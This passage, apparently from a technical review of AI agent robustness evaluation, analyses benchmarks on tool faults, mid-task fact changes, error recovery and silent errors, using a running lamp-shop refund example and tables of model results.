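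Even the light results may make the models look weaker than they are, because the annotator's count includes partial answers while the models had to give complete ones.

### Two disturbances at once

Zheng and colleagues also combined disturbances in five pairs, with 16 tasks per model for each pair and severity. At medium severity, average success was 44.8% with both disturbances and 62.1% with only the more harmful one in each pair. At heavy severity, it was 20.0% and 29.2%, respectively.

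A score below both single results is not surprising in itself, because each disturbance can cause failures that the other doesn't. The published averages imply that success under the less harmful disturbance was about 89% at medium severity and 72% at heavy severity. If the two disturbances caused failures independently, success under both would be roughly

medium: 0.89 × 0.62 ≈ 55%

heavy: 0.72 × 0.29 ≈ 21%

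The heavy result is close to this estimate, but the medium result is about ten points below the estimate. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over different models and pairs.

The interactions were strongest when lookalike tools or a contradictory request were combined with competing results in the tool's output. In the lamp shop, an agent that picks the wrong one of two similar tools might notice its mistake when the output shows a store credit. If the output shows both a credit and a refund, the mistake is much harder to notice.

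Some pairs did less harm than one of their disturbances alone. At heavy severity, vague tool descriptions combined with a distracting request gave a score 11 points higher than the more harmful of the two alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a combination can make a problem more noticeable, or that scores were already too low to fall much further. The five pairs are not a representative sample, because the researchers left out pairs on which nearly every model failed. A tester who expects two disturbances to occur together therefore needs to test that pair.

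### Points lost and share kept

Suppose one agent falls from 90% to 70% under a disturbance, and another falls from 40% to 25%. If C is the clean success rate and D is the disturbed one, a tester can compare them in two ways:

points lost = C − D

share kept = D / C

| Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 90% | 70% | 20 | 78% |
| Weaker agent | 40% | 25% | 15 | 62.5% |

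The difference gives the number of extra failures. If the disturbance affected every refund in the shop, the stronger agent would fail on 20 more refunds per 100, and the weaker one on 15 more. The ratio gives the share of its clean success rate that each agent keeps, and by that measure the stronger agent copes better. The shop should choose the stronger agent either way, because it still completes 70% of refunds with the disturbance. A tester should therefore publish the clean and disturbed rates alongside either measure.

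The difference and the ratio also rank real agents differently. Averaged over the nine disturbances in *AgentHijack*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost two percentage points and UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost six. But Claude started at 4.2%, so it lost almost half of its successes, while UI-TARS lost a quarter. A weak agent can look robust by the difference because it has few points to lose. Claude's ratio is also unreliable, because 4.2% is only about 16 tasks.

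Chen and colleagues use a stricter ratio, the share of tasks solved without interruptions that the agent also solved with them. UI-TARS-1.5-72B solved 77 tasks without interruptions and 60 with them, which gives a simple ratio of 78%. It solved only 37 tasks in both conditions, so its robust success rate is 48%.

The agent therefore solved 23 tasks only when something interrupted it. Interruptions rarely make a task easier, so most of these successes probably come from ordinary variation between runs. The same variation must account for some of the 40 tasks it lost. To find out how many, the tester could run the clean condition twice and calculate the same ratio between the two runs. If that ratio were 60%, a result of 48% with interruptions would be much less alarming.

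Both measures also need a clean score from the same family of tests. *ToolRobustBench* instead subtracts each family's result from one overall clean score, which is 92.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model's success rate with disturbed tool outputs was 31.9%, a loss of 61 points by this method. But it had passed only 75% of the clean tests for that family, so the disturbance itself accounts for a loss of about 43 points.

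### Do injected disturbances resemble real ones?

A test can reproduce pop-ups and lost connections poorly even though they are familiar to anyone who uses a computer. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence from software in use, linking each of the 22 disturbances in *AgentRobustBench* to a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub or to published research. In one report, a user's typing error ended up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the software that connected them to the agent froze.

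The researchers tested 21 models on 199 short tasks. Most were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now old.

| Disturbance | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and reworded requests or descriptions | Less than 5 points |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 10–20 points |
| Misleading names, costs or response times | About 40 points |
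| An error from the first tool call | About 30 points |

The last result contrasts with the near-perfect scores that Rabanser and colleagues found when tools failed. Their test software hid most faults from the agent, whereas in this test the first call always fails.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool-32B solved more clean tasks than LoopTool-8B (77.9% against 71.4%), but it kept 49% of its success rate when the first call failed, compared with 59% for the smaller model. Training on disturbed tasks helped somewhat. A 3-billion-parameter model lost 32 points to failed calls after training on clean tasks and 23 points after training on disturbed ones, even though none of its training tasks included a failed call.

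Zhou and colleagues rechecked every bug report and replaced two that didn't fit, one of which described a fault in a test's scoring program. They acknowledge that four of the 22 disturbances have no exact match among the reports.

Two of those four abbreviate the correct tool's name, and they are also the most damaging in the benchmark. MUA-RL-8B fell from 67.8% to 10.4% under one and 17.4% under the other. In the published example, the change renames the correct tool for looking up a genetic mutation from `mutation_type.find` to `mut_type.find` and gives the original name to a wrong tool. The request as printed doesn't mention cost or speed, so it gives the model no reason to prefer the cheaper or faster tool. This may break the condition that a disturbance doesn't change the right answer, and it makes the 40-point loss weaker evidence about real use.

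Even when a bug report matches a test well, the test can include an error message that was missing in the reported case. The report behind the timeout test describes an agent that waited forever because the software set no time limit, but in the test the model gets a message that the tool has timed out. The report behind the login test describes a missing credential that caused a silent failure, while the test returns an explicit error. An agent that responds well to these messages might still fail without them.

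The benchmarks also define a correct response differently. *AgentRobustBench* gives full credit for repeating the right call after any error, including one caused by invalid credentials. *ToolRobustBench* normally treats a permission refusal as something the agent should not retry. The same behaviour could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

A bug report shows that a failure has happened, but not how often. A shop could estimate the frequency from its own logs and weight its test results by that frequency. If an agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs and 70% of runs with a pop-up, and pop-ups appear in 5% of real runs, its overall success rate would be 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70%, or 89%. If pop-ups appear in half of real runs, it would be 80%.

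## When the facts change during a task

In the fifth stage, the shop lowers its refund limit from $100 to $60 after the agent has read it. An agent can carry on as planned after closing a pop-up, but if it does so here, it refunds $84 instead of $60. To refund the right amount, it must notice that the limit it read earlier is out of date.

A tester who edits a record during a task has to choose a new value that makes the old answer wrong. If the limit fell to $90, the correct refund would still be min(84, 90) = 84, and an agent that never looked at the policy again would pass.

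The timing matters just as much. The limit has to change after the agent has seen the old one, so that there is a change to notice, and before the agent issues the refund, so that $84 is no longer correct when it does.

### How EnvOS defines a change

EnvOS, the framework by Kadu and colleagues (October 2026), describes each change in four parts, written ρ = (δ, τ, c, g).

| Part | In the clinic-booking test | In the lamp shop |
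|---|---|---|
| δ, what changes | The location of a vaccination session | The limit drops from $100 to $60 |
| τ, what triggers it | The agent opens the booking form after seeing the old location | The agent opens the refund form after reading the policy |
| c, how the software discloses it | Not at all, by a reminder to check, or by showing the new location | The same three options for the limit |
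| g, a guard | The change can happen only once | The same |

Normally an action aₜ takes the software from state sₜ to T(sₜ, aₜ). If the trigger condition holds and the guard shows that the change has not yet happened, the new state is δ(T(sₜ, aₜ)) instead. Without the guard, an agent that went back to check the policy and reopened the form could trigger the change again. A rule that lowers the limit by $40 would then lower it a second time, to $20.

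The software updates the database first and creates any notice from the updated record, so it cannot announce a change that did not happen. Kadu and colleagues also keep separate records of the server sending a page and the model receiving it, but neither record proves that the model took in the value.

Before any agent runs, they use scripts to check five things:

- The right record changes once, at the right moment, and no other record changes with it.
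- Whatever the agent can see matches the database.
- A scripted solution can still complete the task after the change.
- A deliberately careless script fails.
- The checker accepts valid records of runs and rejects damaged ones.

A task does not pass a check that cannot run. DigiWorld's checks on starting states also look for tasks that nobody could complete, but a test of stale information must also be tried with the careless script, which never rechecks the source. If that script can pass, the test cannot detect an agent that also fails to recheck. EnvOS found five tasks with this fault in earlier exploratory work.

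### Clinic bookings and insurance claims

In the clinic test, the agent books a patient into a vaccination session using email, a calendar and a booking site. The session moves to another clinic after the agent has seen the original location. Claude Opus 5, since superseded, attempted 16 bookings under each of three conditions, with up to 48 actions per run. At every step, the model received the current page and a list of its own actions and short notes, but no earlier pages.

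In the insurance test, the agent approves a claim after the policy limit has changed. The test used ten claims, allowed up to 40 actions per run, and did not include a condition with only a reminder.

| Test and model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
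| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

The facts changed in all of these runs, so the columns measure the effect of the information on the final screen. Measuring how much harm the change itself did would require matching runs without the change.

In the clinic, Opus 5 followed the reminder's link in only one of 16 runs. Thirteen bookings succeeded with the new location shown but failed with the reminder, and none did the reverse. If the two screens were equally helpful, each of those bookings would be equally likely to favour either one, and all 13 would favour the same screen with probability 2 × 0.5¹³, or about 0.0002. Only two bookings inform the comparison between the reminder and no information, which is too few to show whether reminders help.

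Kadu and colleagues planned 12 such tests, and with that many, some may look significant by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. The clinic result becomes 0.003, still well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Sonnet 5's improvement on insurance claims, with eight claims in favour of the display and none against, has the third-smallest p-value, 0.008, which rises to 0.078 when multiplied by 10.

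That borderline result depends on small decisions about which tests to count and how to score runs. Five of the 12 planned tests never ran or never finished, and correcting only for the seven completed tests would give 0.039. Sonnet 5 also failed one run because it put extra words at the start of the line that reported the result, although it had approved the correct amount. Accepting that run would also bring the corrected value to 0.039. The researchers kept the stricter rules, and settled the list of 12 only after the insurance results were in. A rise from one claim to nine is hard to attribute to luck, but ten claims with one run each provide little evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere.

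The display had a larger effect on Gemini than its score shows. Gemini approved nine claims using the old limit without the display and none with it, but with the display it ran out of actions on five claims before approving anything.

A higher score does not prove that an agent did the calculation, either. The researchers wrote a script that copies whatever limit is on the screen. It approved none of the ten claims correctly without the display and seven with it. Copying failed on the other three because the new limit was higher than the amount due. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got all three right, while Gemini got one.

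### Faults that look like agent failures

When the facts change midway, several faults in the test can produce a believable but wrong verdict on the agent.

| Fault | What happens in the lamp shop | What the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The change comes too early | The agent reads $60 from the start and refunds $60 | The agent noticed the change |
| The change never happens | The limit is still $100, the agent refunds $84, and the checker expects $60 | The agent missed the change |
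| The update never reaches the model | The page shows the new limit, but the harness sends an old screenshot | The agent ignored the new limit |
| The checker has the old answer | The agent refunds $60, and the checker expects $84 | The agent got the amount wrong |

Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects while developing EnvOS, seven of which had already affected runs with a verdict on a model. In three of 12 runs in an early batch, the change in facts never happened because it depended on the agent returning to a particular page. In another case, the model provider reported that the account had reached its usage limit, and the software scored this as the model's failure.

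Some defects would have made the models look better. One faulty rule would have discarded 25 genuine failures as invalid runs.

It can be hard to judge whether a model has received new information. In three of Sonnet 5's earlier clinic failures, the model received the new location as page text but did not open the screenshot that also showed it. The original rules would have excluded these runs. After seeing the results, the researchers decided that text was enough, and they published the results under both the original and revised rules.

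To keep such faults out of the scores, the researchers now decide whether a run is valid before they check whether it succeeded. They repeat runs spoiled by the provider or the harness, up to a fixed limit, so that nobody can keep repeating a run until it gives the desired result. A valid run that uses up its actions counts as a failure.

### Testing the checks with corrupted records

The checks that decide whether a run is valid can also be wrong. To test them, the researchers altered copies of records from real runs, for example so that the change came before the agent saw the old value. They mixed these with valid records that the checks should accept.

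The researchers asked GPT-6 to design one set of cases, giving it the rules and a description of the record format but not the code. They then built the cases themselves. The EnvOS checks accepted all ten valid records, rejected 24 of the 26 corrupted ones, and crashed without a verdict on the other two, which were missing a required file. Simple log checks accepted 19 of the 26 corrupted records.

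A second set of cases was harder, partly because a Gemini agent designed them and wrote the program that generated them. EnvOS caught 25 of the 39 corrupted records, while the simple log checks caught four. EnvOS accepted 12 of the other corrupted records and gave no verdict on two. It also rejected three of the 16 valid records.

The researchers dispute the expected verdicts for 19 of the 55 cases in this set, including three in which the generator had changed nothing. Without the disputed cases, EnvOS caught 25 of 29 corrupted records and accepted two. But they raised the disputes after seeing the scores, so the original count is safer to use.

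The comparison with simple log checks also favours EnvOS, because many of the corruptions were in fields the simple checks never read. In a separate clinic test limited to faults the simple check was designed to find, both methods caught 11 of 12. Most of EnvOS's advantage therefore comes from checking more things, such as whether the model received the page.

### New information from a camera

EnvOS changes one record at a chosen moment. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests a less controlled situation, in which an agent shops or saves videos on a website while receiving footage from a camera the user wears. In one example, someone making a snack asks the agent to order more of the tortillas they are using. The camera first shows only part of the packet, and later footage shows that the agent chose the wrong product.

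The footage advances by eight seconds at each step, however long the model takes to respond. If x is the state of the website, and G⁻ and G⁺ are the sets of acceptable final states before and after new information arrives, that information changes the task from (x, G⁻) to (x, G⁺). The tortillas already in the cart stay there, but the user may no longer want them.

Six models attempted the same 200 tasks under three conditions: with the final requirements written out, with all the footage provided in advance, and with footage and requests arriving during the task. The table gives their average success rates, including those for three small groups of tasks.

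| Tasks | Written requirements | Footage in advance | Updates during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 86.1% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| New footage makes an earlier choice wrong (15 tasks) | 85.6% | 61.1% | 50.0% |
| New footage leaves an earlier choice right (15 tasks) | 88.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| The user swaps one request for another (14 tasks) | 90.5% | 67.9% | 75.0% |

Success was 22.7 percentage points lower with updates during the task than with written requirements. The 26.3% in the paper's abstract is the relative drop. Almost all of the drop also appeared when the agent had the footage in advance, so it came mostly from the difficulty of working out from video what the user meant.

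The models did worse with live updates when they had to notice that an earlier choice was no longer right, but not when the user told them about a new request. This difference is only suggestive, because the groups of tasks are small and each model attempted each task once. The best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, solved 13 of the 15 tasks in which an earlier choice became wrong, whether it received the footage in advance or live. Kimi K2.6 solved four of them with footage in advance and one with live footage.

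Many runs did not require the agent to undo anything. Only 14.6% of the updates arrived when the website already met the original request but needed to change to meet the new one. An agent that was still searching when the update arrived could choose the right item the first time. EnvOS avoids part of this problem by waiting until the agent has seen the old value before changing it.

When agents had to undo something, they sometimes made only part of the correction. On 98 tasks in which the request changed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 73.5% of the time when the change could arrive while it was working, but 53.1% when the change arrived after it had finished. In most of the tasks that made up this difference, it found the right new item but left the old one in place. In the lamp shop, this would mean issuing a $60 refund without cancelling the $84 one.

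Alerts helped much less here than showing the new location did in the clinic. On the 30 tasks with new footage, DeepSeek solved 13 with no alert, 15 when alerted that the scene had changed, and 17 when the alert also described the scene. Terra went from 25 to 26, and Kimi from 8 to 9. One likely reason is that these agents already had the new footage in every condition, whereas the clinic agent could see the new location only if it returned to the source or was shown it.

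Compared with the alert alone, the scene descriptions helped DeepSeek when its earlier choice had become wrong but caused more mistakes when that choice was still right, because DeepSeek sometimes picked the newly visible object instead. A test in which every update requires a new choice would miss this weakness and reward an agent that always changed its choice.

### How often should an agent re-check?

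An agent that reread every source before every action would rarely use stale information, but it would be slow and expensive. Whether a fact is worth rechecking depends on how likely it is to have changed, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much work the check takes.

*ERRAND* (2026) gives a formula for the likelihood of a change. Suppose a fact stops being true at rate λ per step and becomes true again at rate μ. If the agent has just confirmed it, the probability that it is out of date Δ steps later is

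q(Δ) = [λ / (λ + μ)] × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)Δ))

If λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.03, this probability, q, is about 8% after ten steps and approaches 25% over a long run. Suppose a check takes two actions, and a wrong refund is as bad as wasting 20 actions. A simple rule is to check when q × 20 exceeds 2. At these rates, q passes the 10% threshold after about 13 steps. If both rates were 100 times lower, the agent could wait nearly 1,300 steps. If a wrong refund were as bad as wasting 200 actions at the original rates, the agent should check after about one step.

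*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes an agent that decides before each action whether checking its beliefs is worthwhile. It first scores each belief by its importance to the task, its connection to the next action and how reliable it is likely to be.

By this reasoning, it is fair to expect the agent to check the limit again in the insurance test. Kadu and colleagues told it to use the limit "as it stands when you approve" and warned that it could not change an approval afterwards. Without the display, Opus 5 reopened the policy after the change in all ten runs. Sonnet 5 did so in only one with the same instruction, so clear wording is not enough for every model.

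The clinic test is less clear-cut. The instruction told the agent where to find session locations but did not ask it to confirm them at the end. Opening the booking form triggered the change, so an agent that reread the page just before opening the form would still have seen the old location. To catch the change, it had to look again after opening the form. The researchers do not treat failing to look again as disobeying an instruction, and they did not test whether people would have thought to do it.

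The session also moved in 48 of the 51 clinic runs, probably far more often than in a real clinic. An agent that re-checked only as often as real conditions justified could therefore score badly. To measure judgement as well as caution, a test would need many runs in which nothing relevant changes, and a count of the actions used on unnecessary checks.

Even if the agent checks the value immediately before the final action, the value can change between the two. Software can make the agent's job easier by showing the current value on the confirmation screen, as it did in the 15 successful clinic bookings.

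*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent decline to act when it cannot check a fact. For example, if the shop's policy page is down and the limit may have changed, the agent should hold the refund and explain why.

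## Recovering from errors and blocked paths

In the sixth stage, the refund tool times out, and the agent has to work out what happened and what to do next. Researchers use "recovery" for three different results: finishing the task despite the error, restoring the software to its state before the error, or stopping and reporting the problem because the task can no longer be finished.

These results can conflict. Suppose the agent mistakenly refunds $84 for the undamaged lamp in order 4790, and the money has already reached the customer's card. If the agent then refunds order 4817, the right order has its refund but the customer has received $168. The agent can't restore the earlier state, because the shop can't take the money back. If the agent stops, the customer has the $84 they are owed, but it is recorded under the wrong order and a manager has to correct the records.

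A checker that tests only whether order 4817 was refunded would pass the agent that paid twice and fail the one that stopped. One that compares the database with its state before the mistake would fail both. Most shop owners would probably want the agent to stop, so the tester has to decide in advance which result counts as success.

### Retrying, switching and stopping

After a timeout, the right action depends on something the agent can't see directly. In the table's example, the shop also has a refund form, which the agent can use if the refund tool fails.

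| What has happened | Retry the tool | Switch to the form | Stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief network fault | Refund issued | Refund issued | Gives up too soon |
| The tool is down all day | Fails every time | Refund issued | Gives up too soon |
| The payment service behind both is down | Fails every time | Fails every time | Correct |
| The refund went through, but the confirmation got lost | Customer paid twice | Customer paid twice | Correct amount paid, but nobody has confirmed it |

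*BENCH2ROBUST*, an August 2026 study from Amazon by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, builds the first three situations into existing tests of tool-using agents. In some runs, tools fail only temporarily, so retrying can work. In others, the software picks one of two tools that do the same job and blocks it for the whole run, so the agent has to switch. In the rest, it blocks every route to the goal. For retail tasks, the researchers can also add five alternative tools to the usual 16, such as a product search by name alongside the lookup by product number.

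Each call to a tool that is not blocked has a 40% chance of triggering one of nine random faults. Six of these produce an explicit error, such as a timeout, a refused login or an unknown field name. The other three are silent. The response looks normal but has missing data, an out-of-date status or a number that is off by 10–25%. The software triggers at most five random faults per run, and no more than two in a row on the same tool.

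If a test uses only random faults, an agent could score well through luck or habit. The same tool never has more than two faults in a row, so an agent that repeats every failed call will always get a normal response by the third attempt. It would appear to recover well without considering whether a retry made sense. But an agent that sensibly switches to another tool may hit a new fault there and fail.

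An agent's recovery score also depends on the mix of faults. If 80% of timeouts clear by the next call, an agent that always retries will recover from 80% of them, and a tester could raise or lower its score by changing that percentage. Testers can avoid this by deciding before the run whether a tool will stay blocked, because an agent that only retries can't pass a run in which it has to switch.

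Chen and colleagues tested seven open models on ten task sets. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. In the remaining one, Qwen3-8B gained six points on a set of only 50 airline tasks. The researchers estimate the noise on their smallest sets at 5–7 points, so this gain and a few of the smaller drops may be due to chance.

The largest drop came on a set of 473 retail tasks, which also shows how much the models differed.

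| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 49.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9% | 25.2% |

All seven models have newer successors. Without faults, their scores are within seven points of each other, so a tester who ran only the fault-free condition would have had little reason to prefer MiniMax-M2.5 to Qwen3-4B.

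The published scores do not separate runs in which retrying was enough from runs that required switching. They measure how much the faults reduced success, but not which decisions the agents got wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-4B had dealt with two of a customer's three requests when an order lookup returned an error. It transferred the customer to a human without retrying the lookup.

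Chen and colleagues did not score whether agents correctly stop when a task is impossible. They used the runs with every route blocked for training only, because the original checkers give no credit for a task that nobody can complete. The evaluation therefore penalizes an agent for giving up too soon but not for never giving up.

### Advice that helps in the test and could hurt in the shop

Simple advice recovered much of the success that Qwen3-4B had lost to faults. The researchers added text to the model's instructions that listed alternative tools, estimated the chance of recovery after each kind of error, and gave rules such as retrying at least once before trying anything else. On 402 retail tasks kept out of training, this raised the model's success rate with faults from 20.1% to 36.9%.

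They also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The trained model reached 26.4% without the text and 40.8% with it. Its success rate without faults stayed at about 64%, so the training did not make it worse at ordinary work.

On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, the rules and the list of alternatives raised success by 10.5 points without the estimates, while the estimates alone added 1.7. In the 402-task test, the software also updated the estimates after each run using the checker's verdict, which a shop would not normally have.

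Retrying is safe in this test because a call that returns an explicit error never changes the database. Chen and colleagues say they don't simulate requests that take effect before they fail. The lost confirmation in the last row of the first table is an example from the lamp shop. If one timeout in ten happened this way, an agent that always retried would pay the customer twice after one timeout in ten, yet it would do very well on this benchmark.

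### Why another study found almost no loss

Rabanser and colleagues included failing tools in their study of reliability and found that most models scored near the maximum under faults. In BENCH2ROBUST, by contrast, models kept between 35% and 86% of their clean success rate on the 473 retail tasks, though the two tests differ in several ways.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
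| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Seven open models |
| Calls in which the agent sees a fault | About 2%, going by the published pseudocode | Up to 40% |
| Fault types | Seven; timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures make up 90% of faults | Nine; silent errors make up 35% of random faults |
| Tools blocked for a whole run | No | In some runs |
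| Tasks | 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks | Ten sets of 50–473 tasks |

The fault rate alone could explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on the 402 retail tasks with milder settings.

| Calls with a random fault | Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6% |
| 20% | 35.3% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 53.2% |
| None | About 64% |

The model lost about 11 points when 5% of calls had faults. If the loss is proportional to the fault rate, the model would lose between four and five points at 2%, or about one of the 26 airline tasks or seven of the 165 GAIA questions. Even this small model might therefore have looked almost unaffected in the other study.

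The models could also account for part of the difference, since the newest ones in the study by Rabanser and colleagues are much more capable. Silent errors and blocked tools may have made the Amazon test harder too. Neither study isolates the cause, because the two had no models or fault settings in common. Running GPT-5.5 on the Amazon tasks with faults in 5% and then 40% of calls would help separate the effect of the model from that of the fault rate.

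### Returning to an earlier state

A computer-use agent often gets into trouble without any tool failing. It may open the wrong menu or overwrite a cell, and then need to get back to where it was. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, published in October 2026, test this ability with a method they call RETRACE. It works in four steps:

1. The agent completes a task from OSWorld or from WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. The software replays the recorded actions three times, and the researchers keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
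2. They choose one step of the run as the target. The software replays the run up to that step, and a copy of the same model then takes one or more deliberately wrong actions.
3. The agent gets a limited number of steps, at most ten, to return to the target.
4. The software compares the screen with the target's screenshot and replays the rest of the recorded actions. The recovery counts only if the screens match and the task's checker passes at the end.

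If s* is the target state, s′ is the state the agent leaves, g is the task's checker and aₜ, …, a_T are the remaining recorded actions, then

recovery = 1 if screen(s′) ≈ screen(s*) and g(state after replaying aₜ, …, a_T from s′) = 1

and 0 otherwise. The screens match if a standard measure of image similarity gives at least 0.99 out of 1.

The replay is meant to find changes that the screen doesn't show. Suppose the wrong actions switch the shop's refund method to store credit, and the agent then returns to the order list. The list looks the same as before, so a comparison of screenshots would count this as a recovery. But the replayed clicks then issue store credit instead of a refund, and the checker fails the run. Repeating the original run three times beforehand makes such a failure less likely to be due to a slow page or some other accident.

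However, the replay can reveal a hidden change only if the change affects the remaining actions or something the checker reads, so a deleted customer address could go unnoticed here too.

Bang and colleagues compared their method, RETRACE, with human judgement. For each of three alternative methods, they took 50 cases where it disagreed with RETRACE and asked people whether the agent had restored the target.

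| Alternative method | How often people agreed with RETRACE instead |
|---|---|
| Replay without comparing screens | 82% |
| Comparing screens without a replay | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 54% |

The first result supports checking the screen as well as replaying the actions. The last is close to what chance would produce with 50 cases, so it doesn't show that RETRACE is more accurate than a model judge. The people disagreed with each other in 18% of cases, which suggests that "the same state" is partly a matter of opinion.

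### What the instruction to recover changes

Bang and colleagues tested five models under two conditions. In one, the agent continued its original task from the wrong state. In the other, it was told to return to the target. Recovery was 17.86 percentage points higher with the instruction, averaged over the Linux and Windows tests. The researchers conclude from this that agents can recover but rarely do so on their own.

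But the agent that received the instruction also saw a screenshot of the target, labelled as the state to return to, so it knew that something had gone wrong and exactly where to go. An agent in ordinary use has to notice the mistake and choose a sensible point to return to before it can start recovering, and the 17.86 points do not measure either ability.

The scores without the instruction are also hard to interpret. On OSWorld, these scores dropped for the three general-purpose models as the agents got more steps.

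| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that more steps don't solve the problem. But an agent that is still trying to finish its task has no reason to stop at the target. With two steps, it may close the wrong menu and happen to be at the target when the test ends. With ten, it may close the menu and keep working, so that its screen no longer matches. It has then failed to restore the earlier state, even though it has made more progress on the task. Recording whether the agent passed through the target and whether it finished the task would show how often this happened.

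EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, two models specially trained to operate computers, gained much less from the instruction. The researchers suggest that training on runs that only move forward may have weakened their ability to go back. That is plausible, but they didn't test either model before and after this training. With the instruction and a summary of the target, EvoCUA-32B restored at most 4% of the short OSWorld cases but 14–20% of the Windows ones, depending on its settings.

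### Does going back help to finish?

Restoring an earlier state is useful mainly if the agent then completes its task. Bang and colleagues first estimated the potential benefit by restoring earlier states themselves. They took 83 OSWorld runs that EvoCUA-32B had failed, used another model to find where each run went wrong, replayed the run to a point before the error, and let EvoCUA-32B continue from there. With one or two attempts, it succeeded more often this way than by restarting the task, probably because it kept the work it had already done correctly. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose to five.

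In a fuller test, the agents had to restore the earlier state themselves. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked each run for errors and chose the point to return to. The agent had ten steps to get back to that point, then resumed the task. The table gives the average success rate and its spread over two runs of the benchmark.

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
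| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70% | 71.81 ± 1.51% | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76 ± 0.64% | 41.56 ± 4.14% | +2.80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55% | 15.74 ± 0.65% | −1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39% | 51.55 ± 2.54% | −3.33 |

The paper describes the gains as measurable, but they are small compared with the variation between runs. Sonnet 4.6's gain, roughly five OSWorld tasks, was about the same as the difference between its two runs with recovery. The losses of the two specialised agents are no more certain. With only two runs per condition, all four changes could be ordinary variation.

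The best evidence of a benefit comes from a separate test of Qwen3.5-9B with three runs per condition. When the agent saw its history up to the target but not the mistakes that followed, its success rate rose from 39.38 ± 1.17% to 44.26 ± 1.90%. This was the best of four versions tested, and the other three gained 0.8 to 1.7 points, so part of the larger gain may be luck.

Even a firm gain would not prove that going back caused it. The agents with recovery also got extra steps that didn't count towards their normal limit, and a second model told them when they had made a mistake. A fairer comparison would give the other agents the same warnings and extra steps, but let them continue from where they were.

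Returning to the wrong place can also do harm. After each recovery attempt, the software cut the agent's history back to the target and told the agent that the environment had been restored, even if it had not been. In one example, a terminal window covered the list of fonts that should have been on the screen, but the agent scrolled to look for Times New Roman as if the list were still open. Checking the screen before reporting a successful recovery would avoid some of these mistakes.

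### Errors that look like normal answers

An agent can't recover from an error it hasn't noticed. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) measures how much this matters, using a benchmark of 400 tasks with simulated tools for work such as booking travel or checking prices. Each task has one version without faults and four with a fault. The fault affects a chosen step and returns the same prepared response to every model, so no model gets an easier fault by luck.

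A fault can be explicit, such as a "service unavailable" message, or silent, such as a price that contradicts another field in the same response. It can also be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. The researchers had a model write the silent errors and asked it to change values that later steps need and to make the errors obvious to a careful reader.

The table shows how often nine models recovered after a fault. A model recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when there was none. The models had been warned that tools might fail.

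| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Recovery was about 37 points lower for silent errors than for explicit ones, averaged over temporary and permanent faults. Temporary faults give the clearest comparison, because calling the tool again returns a correct answer whether the error was silent or explicit. The models usually made a second call after an explicit error, so most of the 54-point difference probably comes from failing to detect that the first answer was wrong.

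BENCH2ROBUST seems to give the opposite result. With the usual set of tools, Qwen3-4B passed 21–34% of runs with silent errors but only 6–15% of runs with explicit ones. This may be because a call with a silent error still takes effect in the Amazon test, and the altered value may not matter for the task, whereas an explicit error leaves the work undone until the agent tries again. But Zhu and colleagues deliberately damage values that the agent needs. In the lamp shop, a wrong delivery date would be harmless, while a wrong price would change the refund. A tester should therefore damage a value that the correct result depends on.

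The study also tested stronger models with explicit faults. When one tool failed once with a clear error and the agents had no warning, GPT-5.5's success rate fell only from 70% to 67%. This small drop is consistent with the near-maximum scores Rabanser and colleagues report for most models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest success rate without faults, fell from 77% to 49%. Strong performance without faults therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will retry a failed call. All these models have since been superseded.

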